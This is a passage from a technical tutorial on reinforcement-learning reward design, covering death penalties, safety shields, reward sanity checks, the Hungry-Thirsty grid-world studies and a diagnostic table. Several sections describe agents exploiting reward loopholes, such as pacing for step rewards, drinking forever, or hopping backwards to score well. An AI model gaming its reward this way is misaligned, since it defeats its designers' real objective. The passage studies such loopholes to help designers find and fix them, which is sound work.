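The final penalty must still leave foraging as the best policy. At b = 0 and F = 10, the agent should forage until D reaches 90 and hide after that, so food per step would rise during training and then collapse. A very low starting penalty is also risky if there is a step cost. With a cost of 0.5 per step, dying is better than hiding whenever D is below 50. There must also be a food reward. In *RLVP* (2026), training with a penalty and no reward for the outcome ended with zero success in every run.

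A variant delays the end of the episode instead of the penalty. In *Real-Time Motion Planning with Dynamic Hazards* (2026), leaving the permitted area doesn't end the episode at first, "to avoid degenerate policies", but later it does. If a fatal trip in the standard foraging problem only sent the agent home with the penalty of 100, the agent could still collect future bonuses, and the threshold would fall from 22.2 to about 11.2. The agent would have to relearn the difference when death began to end the episode.

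### Blocking fatal actions

The remaining option is to prevent fatal actions, so the agent doesn't have to learn from them. A shield is a program that calculates how risky each available action is and removes those above a limit. *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues, 2022) tested one in a two-player version of Snake, where each snake tries to be the first to eat all the apples of its own colour and loses if it crashes.

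The Q-learner used α = 0.1, γ = 0.5 and ε = 0.6. It received 10 for an apple, 50 for winning and −100 for losing. The shield looked 15 steps ahead and blocked corridors where the risk of collision was too high. In 100 games after training, the agent with the shield won 96, and the agent trained without it won 54. The shielded agent never lost a game through a collision during training.

The comparison favours the shield because the learner's only input was the distance to the next apple. That input didn't include the other snake's position, so no number of penalties could have taught the learner when to avoid it. The shield had a model of both snakes' positions, their possible moves and the probability of each move, and it didn't need the rewards. A designer with such a model of a small foraging problem would often have nearly everything that value iteration requires.

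*Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) compared PPO with and without a shield in two small grid worlds, averaging five runs per setting. On a slippery path beside lava, shielded agents earned high rewards early and had few accidents, while unshielded agents reached a reasonable reward but kept falling in. In the second world, which had a patrolling opponent, the unshielded agent's reward stayed low and the opponent kept catching it. The unshielded agent did not fail by hiding in either world, so the tests show that shields prevent accidents but not that they stop agents from hiding. The software generates the model for these grids automatically but works only for small state spaces.

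A strict shield can keep an agent away from food. Könighofer and colleagues found that blocking every action with more than a 1 per cent risk stopped the snake from eating apples whenever there was a slight chance of a crash, which gave its opponent time to win. In the foraging problem, any limit below 10 per cent blocks all trips, and any higher limit blocks none.

A shield becomes useful when it can block dangerous trips and still allow safe ones. Suppose a predator is visible half the time, and trips have a 19 per cent risk when it is visible and a 1 per cent risk when it isn't. A shield with a 5 per cent risk limit then allows only the safer trips. These are worth making even at F = 10 with the default bonus and penalty, where hiding was the best policy at an average risk of 10 per cent. The agent's own state must also include whether the predator is visible, or the agent will confuse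 moments when the shield allows trips with moments when it blocks them.

When a shield is combined with optimistic starting values, the max in the Q-learning update should cover only the actions that the shield allows. *Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning with Viability-Based Action Shielding for Hypersonic Longitudinal Flight* (2026), which uses tabular Q-learning, restricts the actions to prevent "optimistic value propagation through infeasible actions". Suppose b = 0, F = 30 and every Q-value starts at 200, including one for a blocked jump off a cliff. The agent never tries the jump, so its value stays at 200. If the max includes that value, staying settles at 198 and foraging at about 195, so the agent hides instead of foraging.

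The designer should also expect to keep the shield after training. In a further Snake experiment with a neural-network learner, Könighofer and colleagues tested each agent for 1,000 games without the shield. The agent trained without a shield won 870, and the one trained with a 1 per cent limit won 698. Adding a penalty of 100 for each blocked action raised the second agent's wins to 776. With the shield on, all the agents won between 906 and 925.

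## How to check a reward function and diagnose a trained agent

A designer can find many faults in a reward function with a few lines of arithmetic before training the agent. Knox and colleagues, who reviewed the driving rewards discussed earlier, developed eight "sanity checks" for this purpose. Two are most useful for a foraging agent. One compares the ranking of a few outcomes under the reward function with the designer's own ranking, and the other calculates how much risk the reward function makes worthwhile.

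### Ranking a success, an idle run and a death

The designer writes down three complete trajectories, one in which the agent succeeds, one in which it stays idle, and one in which it dies. The designer then ranks them by preference, computes the return of each under the proposed reward, and checks whether the returns give the same ranking. If they don't, the reward has a flaw, though not necessarily a serious one.

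In the foraging problem, the successful trajectory could be one safe trip followed by staying in the shelter for good. With F = 10, its return is 110, compared with 100 for never going out and −100 for dying on the first trip. Hiding is still the best policy, even though these returns are in the order the designer wants. The three trajectories don't account for how often a trip ends in death, so the list needs a fourth item, a trip with the true 10 per cent risk. Its expected return is 89, which is less than the 100 for never going out.

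Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, turn the comparison into a single number, the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient. It takes every pair of trajectories that a person has ranked and counts the pairs on which the reward agrees (P) and disagrees (Q). Without ties, the coefficient is

(P − Q)/(P + Q)

so it runs from −1 for opposite orders to 1 for identical ones. (Ties enlarge the denominator.) Their example is a car that earns 10 for a safe drive, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. A car that crashes on one drive in ten has an expected return of 4, which is better than staying parked, but most people would rather leave it parked. The two orders disagree on one pair out of six, so the coefficient is 4/6, or 0.67.

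A designer who wants the agent to forage would rank a safe trip first, then a trip with a 10 per cent risk, then staying, then a fatal trip. Four of the rewards from earlier sections compare with that order as follows:

| Reward | Safe trip | Risky trip | Staying | Fatal trip | Coefficient | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F = 10, bonus of 1 | 110 | 89 | 100 | −100 | 0.67 | Hide |
| F = 30, bonus of 1 | 130 | 107 | 100 | −100 | 1 | Forage |
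| F = 30, bonus of 1, food ends the episode | 30 | 17 | 100 | −100 | 0.33 | Hide |
| F = 10, step cost of 2 | −190 | −181 | −200 | −100 | −0.33 | Forage |

The reward in the last row has the lowest coefficient, even though its best policy is good. With a step cost of 2, dying has a higher return than making one trip and then staying indoors for life. Foraging on every step has a higher return than either, but none of the four trajectories includes it. So a low coefficient is only a reason to look more closely at a reward, and the coefficient depends a lot on which trajectories the designer picks. Muslimani and colleagues recommend using different kinds of trajectories. In their test domain, scores from 12 trajectories correlated highly with scores from 1,200.

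All the trajectories should begin in the same state. Muslimani and colleagues prove that potential-based shaping then leaves the coefficient unchanged, whereas it can reverse the order of a pair if the starting states differ. It also helps to include a trajectory that repeats the most rewarded behaviour. For the agent that received 2 for each step towards the food, that behaviour is pacing, which has a return of 100.5, compared with 46.5 for walking to the food.

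### The risk at which trying and staying idle are equal

For the second check, the designer asks how dangerous a trip could be before staying idle had the same expected return. If S, I and X are the returns of the successful, idle and fatal trajectories, and q is the risk of death, the two are equal when

(1 − q)S + qX = I, so q = (S − I)/(S − X)

In the foraging problem, this gives F/(F + K), the limit on risk derived earlier. This limit is 4.8 per cent at F = 10 and 13 per cent at F = 30, and the true risk of 10 per cent lies between the two.

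Under this reward, foraging is worthwhile if the agent completes more than K/F safe trips for each fatal one. That threshold is 20 at F = 10 and about 7 at F = 30. The actual number is nine, which is enough at F = 30 but not at F = 10.

A designer should also compare the limit with the acceptable risk, whatever the current risk is. If losing one agent in eight per trip is too many, F = 30 is too high, even though it makes the agent eat.

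Both checks need the learner's own discount factor. With no discounting and 500 steps left, an agent that stays in the shelter collects 500, and one that first makes a safe trip collects 530. The limit on risk at F = 30 then falls to 30/630, or 4.8 per cent, and the check wrongly predicts that a Q-learner with γ = 0.99 should stay in the shelter.

### What the checks found in published driving rewards

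Knox and colleagues applied both checks to research on reinforcement learning for self-driving cars. They reviewed 19 publications and studied ten in detail, often writing to the researchers for missing information. They had enough information to compute the returns for nine of the ten, and did so without discounting.

They compared a car that stays parked with a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination. Under seven of the nine rewards, the car that crashed had the higher return, presumably because the reward for driving halfway was larger than the penalty for the collision. Under those seven, driving would be better than staying parked no matter how likely the halfway crash was.

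They then converted the acceptable risk into kilometres driven per collision. If a reward scores driving and parking equally at nine successful drives per crash, the car covers nine and a half route lengths per collision, because the drive that crashes ends halfway. They compared these distances with rough estimates for US drivers, based on police-reported collisions. None of the nine rewards required the car to drive more safely than a legally drunk 16- or 17-year-old. Even under the strictest reward, driving would have scored at least as well as parking for a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as such a driver.

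One of the nine came from a paper about a racing video game, where real-world safety standards don't fit. The estimate for drunk teenagers is also crude, but a factor of 2,000 leaves plenty of room for error.

These rewards penalize collisions too lightly, which is the opposite of the fault that makes an agent hide. Their designers may have kept the penalties low because they worried that the cars would never learn to move. Knox and colleagues reply that the true reward should keep the right tolerance for risk, while a temporary shaping reward phases in the collision penalty, like the growing death penalty in the previous section.

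Several of their other checks also apply to foraging. One is for missing attributes, as when a reward has no term for food. Another is for redundant attributes, which measure the same outcome twice, as the survival bonus and the death penalty do when an agent dies. They also treat designing a reward by trial and error as a warning sign. All eight research groups that explained how they had designed their rewards had tuned them by hand until the car drove satisfactorily.

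### The Hungry-Thirsty grid world

Researchers have used a small grid world called Hungry-Thirsty, whose task is easy to describe, to study how well people design rewards. *Where Do Rewards Come From?* (Singh, Lewis and Barto, 2009) introduced it as a 6 × 6 grid with walls that divide it into four rooms. Food is in one randomly chosen corner and water in another. The agent can move, eat or drink. Eating relieves its hunger for one step, and it can't eat while thirsty. After a drink, thirst returns with probability 0.1 per step.

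The task metric is the number of steps on which the agent isn't hungry. Drinking doesn't add to this number, but an agent that never drinks soon can't eat. The best policy is therefore to eat until thirst returns, walk to the water, drink and walk back.

The reward depends only on whether the agent is hungry and whether it is thirsty, so a designer has to choose four numbers. The obvious choice is to give a reward of 1 whenever the agent isn't hungry and 0 otherwise, which matches the task metric exactly.

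### The best reward for a limited learner

Singh and colleagues tested 3,240 combinations of the four numbers. Each agent was a tabular Q-learner with ε-greedy exploration, γ = 0.99 and initial Q-values near zero, and ran for 75,000 steps. For each reward, they tried several step sizes and exploration rates and kept the best average result, so poor settings are unlikely to explain the differences.

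The reward that copied the task metric did very poorly. These two were compared with it in the search:

| State | Copy of the task metric | Best reward found |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry and thirsty | 0 | −0.05 |
| Hungry, not thirsty | 0 | −0.01 |
| Thirsty, not hungry | 1 | 1 |
| Neither | 1 | 0.5 |

Singh and colleagues suggest that the copy failed because it had no negative rewards to make Q-values near zero optimistic. This optimism doesn't fully explain the best reward's advantage, because the best reward also did better than every reward that penalised hunger but ignored thirst.

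The reward function's two penalties differ by 0.04, so a hungry agent loses 0.04 more per step when it is also thirsty. Every reward function that beat the best one that ignored thirst also had an extra penalty for being thirsty while hungry, and 0.04 gave the best results. Some reward functions that gave a larger relative reward for not being thirsty kept the agent free of thirst for longer, but it ate less.

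*Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, a longer paper by Singh, Lewis and colleagues, defines the optimal reward as the one under which a given learner scores highest on the task metric, averaged over the environments it may face. If the metric is among the candidate rewards, the optimal reward can't do worse than the metric for that learner. It can do better because the learner has limited time and explores imperfectly. A perfect planner with the same objective would gain nothing from a hint about water.

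In another experiment in that paper, food was in closed boxes, which the agent had to open before it could eat. In one version, the boxes stayed empty for the first 10,000 of 20,000 steps. The best of 54,000 reward functions gave a hungry agent a smaller penalty just after it opened a box. Agents therefore practised opening boxes while they were empty, and already knew how to open them when the food appeared.

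Sorg, Singh and Lewis claim in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness* that well-designed internal rewards can help a limited agent serve its designer's goals. In *Strong Mitigation*, Bratman, Singh and colleagues also separate the reward that guides the agent from the objective that evaluates it. Both approaches still need a task metric, because the search for a good reward has to score every candidate.

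### Thirty experts and four numbers

In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) gave the same task to 30 people from four US research universities, all of whom had studied or used reinforcement learning. Seventeen were PhD students, one was a postdoctoral researcher, and the rest were master's students or advanced undergraduates.

Each participant had an hour to choose the four numbers, a learning algorithm and its settings, and had to train at least three agents. They thought aloud while they worked and submitted their best combination at the end. The designers of the ten best agents would each get a $10 bonus. Episodes lasted 200 steps. The first 12 participants struggled with a 6 × 6 grid, so the researchers gave the other 18 a 4 × 4 grid.

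Booth and colleagues checked each submitted reward by using value iteration to solve the task twice, once with the participant's reward and discount factor and once with the copy of the task metric. They then compared how long the two resulting agents stayed fed. With food and water in neighbouring corners, 83 per cent of the rewards passed, but only 47 per cent also passed with food and water as far apart as possible. The other 53 per cent specified the wrong task for at least some layouts, so more training would not have fixed them.

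Overfitting was common as well. A reward is overfitted if it works well with one algorithm or set of settings but does worse than some alternative across a wider range. The researchers retrained agents on every reward each participant had tried, using standard versions of three neural-network algorithms. They counted a participant's final reward as overfitted if, with any of the three, one of that participant's earlier rewards produced over 20,000 more fed steps across 5,000 episodes (4 per episode). Of the 22 participants who had tried several rewards and submitted one that passed at least the easy layouts, 15 (68 per cent) had overfitted.

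With one of these algorithms, a reward that one participant discarded kept an agent fed for about 28 steps per episode, while the reward the participant submitted kept it fed for 0.2 steps. The test is strict, though, because a single algorithm was enough to fail it, and participants had only been asked to make one combination work.

### Rewards that work for only one learner

In a much larger test without people, Booth and colleagues trained Q-learners on 5,196 reward functions and ranked the functions by how long the agents stayed fed during training. Changing γ from 0.99 to 0.8 produced an almost unrelated ranking, with a correlation of 0.07 between the two. Changing the step size from 0.25 to 0.05 gave a correlation of 0.11.

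One reward function gave 0.1 when the agent was neither hungry nor thirsty and −1 otherwise. Agents were fed for about 47 steps per episode with γ = 0.8, but only about 6 with γ = 0.99. If the Q-values started near zero, optimistic initial values may explain the gap. A reward of −1 per step forever has a discounted sum of −5 at γ = 0.8 and −100 at γ = 0.99, so the agent with γ = 0.99 would have to explore for much longer before its estimates became realistic.

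Some of the changes with γ may occur simply because γ can change which policy is best, as it does in the foraging problem. The researchers had removed only rewards that obviously made endless drinking the best policy. The step size can't change which policy is best, so the low correlation of 0.11 is better evidence that rewards suit particular learners.

This makes searching for an optimal reward look less attractive, because the search deliberately fits the reward to one learner. Singh and colleagues found that the best reward should distinguish between thirsty and non-thirsty states. In the version with 200-step episodes, however, the best reward at γ = 0.99 gave −0.05 for hunger and 0.5 for being fed, regardless of thirst. The results don't contradict each other, because the two searches used different sets of numbers, but a designer couldn't safely apply either result to another set-up.

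Booth and colleagues propose using two reward functions. One defines the task and stays fixed, while the other trains the agent and can be tuned like the step size or any other setting of the learner. For foraging, the fixed reward would be food eaten. A designer who changes the algorithm should expect to tune the training reward again.

### Why scoring each state separately misleads

Most participants (83 per cent) chose reward values by asking how good it was to be in each state. By this reasoning, the best state, being neither hungry nor thirsty, gets 1, the worst, being both, gets −1, and the other two get values in between. Only 30 per cent mentioned that rewards add up over time or that it matters how often the agent visits a state.

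One participant's reward function gave −0.05 per step when the agent was both hungry and thirsty, 0.5 when it was only one of these, and 1 when it was neither. An agent can collect 0.5 per step without ever eating if it stands at the water and drinks on every step, because it is then never thirsty. The reward function allows this even though its ranking of individual states seems reasonable.

Suppose that every move succeeds, and compare this with an agent that walks to the food, eats until it is thirsty, and returns to drink:

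| Distance between food and water | Average reward for drinking forever | Average reward for going back and forth |
|---|---|---|
| 3 steps | 0.50 | 0.62 |
| 9 steps | 0.50 | 0.39 |

These are the shortest and longest distances on the 4 × 4 grid. Over nine steps, the agent has only a 39 per cent chance of reaching the food before it gets thirsty, so it spends much of its time walking. Using value iteration, Booth and colleagues also found that this reward passed with food and water in neighbouring corners and failed with them in opposite corners.

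The reward of 0.5 for being hungry but not thirsty acts as a survival bonus, even though it isn't labeled as one. To find it, the designer has to compare the reward the agent would get by staying in each tolerable state forever with the reward it would get by doing the task.

Although 97 per cent of participants shaped their rewards, hardly any needed to, because all the available algorithms could learn from a reward that copied the task metric. In a further test of 107 rewards, this copy was the best one for two of the four algorithms. It did very badly for Singh and colleagues' Q-learner, so the best choice clearly depends on the learner, but it makes sense to try the plain metric first.

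### Newer tools for designers

Muslimani and colleagues tested whether their coefficient helps people choose between reward functions. Eleven practitioners saw pairs of Hungry-Thirsty reward functions and had to pick the one in each pair that would train the better agent. They chose correctly 65 per cent of the time with only the four numbers, 93 per cent with the coefficient, and 95 per cent with the coefficient and a chart of the rankings.

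The result probably overstates how useful the coefficient is. The "expert" ranking came from the task metric, so it contained none of the mistakes a real expert might make. The researchers also deliberately included reward functions that score states by their immediate appeal, and participants chose between finished reward functions instead of writing their own. In a later study, *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026), participants tuned the reward for landing a simulated spacecraft. Ten of the 11 chose dense rewards over sparse ones, much like the experts who shaped their Hungry-Thirsty rewards without needing to.

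Language models now do some of this trial and error. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compares methods in which a model writes a reward, trains an agent, and revises the reward based on the results. One of these methods, CARD, automates the ranking check. Before training an agent on a new reward, it tests whether that reward ranks successful trajectories from earlier rounds above failed ones.

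In the comparison, only four of 30 design choices clearly helped, including scoring rewards by task success and giving the model a summary of the feedback.

It also found that unwanted behaviour could score highly. On two tasks in which a simulated humanoid had to walk or crawl, 9 of 67 trained agents earned more than 75 per cent of the benchmark's own reward, and the raters judged all nine unnatural. Scripted agents that hopped backwards or rocked in place scored about as well. The raters were two of the paper's authors, but the scripted agents' scores show the same problem without relying on their ratings. A task metric can have loopholes too, so the designer should watch some test episodes as well as computing the metric.

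### Diagnosing a trained agent

When a trained agent performs poorly, the designer should first measure how much food it eats over several test episodes without random actions. Even an agent that always forages has a one in ten chance of dying on its first trip and eating nothing, so one test with no food eaten could be bad luck, but ten in a row almost certainly are not. The designer should record food per step as well as per episode.

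Next, the designer should log each term of the reward separately. At F = 30, the averages per episode would be:

| Agent | Survival bonus | Food reward | Death penalty | Total | Discounted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always stays | 500 | 0 | 0 | 500 | 99 |
| Always forages | 9 | 270 | −100 | 179 | 164 |
| Acts at random | 19 | 270 | −100 | 189 | 159 |

The separate terms show where the hiding agent's 500 comes from. If the agent eats and the food term is still zero, the code that rewards eating isn't working. Hiding ranks last in the discounted column, which suggests that the reward isn't the problem.

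If an unexpected term dominates, Knox and colleagues suggest taking a trajectory with the unwanted behaviour, changing as little as possible to remove it, and comparing the two returns. If the original has the higher return, the reward probably has a loophole.

The third step is to count how often the agent tried to forage during training and how those trips ended. With ε = 0.1, a hiding agent should make about 500 trips in 10,000 steps. A count near zero means exploration has failed or ended too soon. About 50 of the 500 trips should be fatal, give or take 13, and a very different number means the designer has misjudged the risk. When food is far away, the designer should count visits to every cell on the route to see where the agent turns back. Booth and colleagues gave their participants a similar display, a map of where the agent had spent its time, next to separate graphs of the task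 metric and the return.

For a small problem, the fourth step is to solve it exactly by value iteration, using the training code's reward and discount factor. Hungry-Thirsty on a 4 × 4 grid has only 64 states for each placement of food and water. The designer should solve all 12 placements, since more than a third of the experts' rewards passed in the easy placements and failed in the hard ones.

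Finally, the designer compares the learned policy with the solution:

| | The agent hides | The agent forages |
|---|---|---|
| **The solution hides** | The reward is at fault | Training hasn't finished, and more of it will make the agent hide |
| **The solution forages** | The learner or its state is at fault | Both are fine, unless the task metric says otherwise |

The case in the top right cell is easy to miss because the agent seems to be doing well. If a designer sees it collecting plenty of food and trains it for longer, it may stop collecting food.

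If the learner is at fault, the designer can narrow down the cause by filling the Q-table with the solved values and continuing training. If the agent now keeps foraging, it had only failed to discover the food. If it goes back to hiding, exploration isn't the main problem. The step size may be so large that a single death can send even an agent with correct Q-values back into the shelter for hundreds of steps.

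### From symptom to remedy

| Symptom | Likely cause | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The agent hides, and so does the exact solution | The food reward is too small for the bonus and death penalty | Raise F above the foraging threshold, or lower b or D |
| The agent eats, but the food term stays at zero | The reward code never runs | Correct the code |
| The solution forages, but training included few trips | Exploration ended early, or untried actions started too low | Raise the starting values, or let ε shrink more slowly |
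| The agent leaves the shelter but turns back before the food | The route is too long to complete by chance | Start some episodes near the food, or add potential-based shaping |
| The agent hides for long periods after each death | The step size is too large | Reduce it during training |
| The agent starves in the shelter although the solution eats in time | The state leaves out hunger | Add hunger to the state |
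| The agent dies early and on purpose | The step cost outweighs the death penalty | Lower the step cost |
| The agent is busy and earns reward but never eats | A small reward pays repeatedly | Remove it, or turn it into a potential |
| The agent eats during training but not in tests | Its only trips are random | Treat it as a hiding agent |
| The reward works in one layout and fails in another | The designer tuned it to a single case | Solve every layout before training |
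| The agent scores well on food but behaves badly | The task metric leaves something out | Correct the metric first, then the reward |
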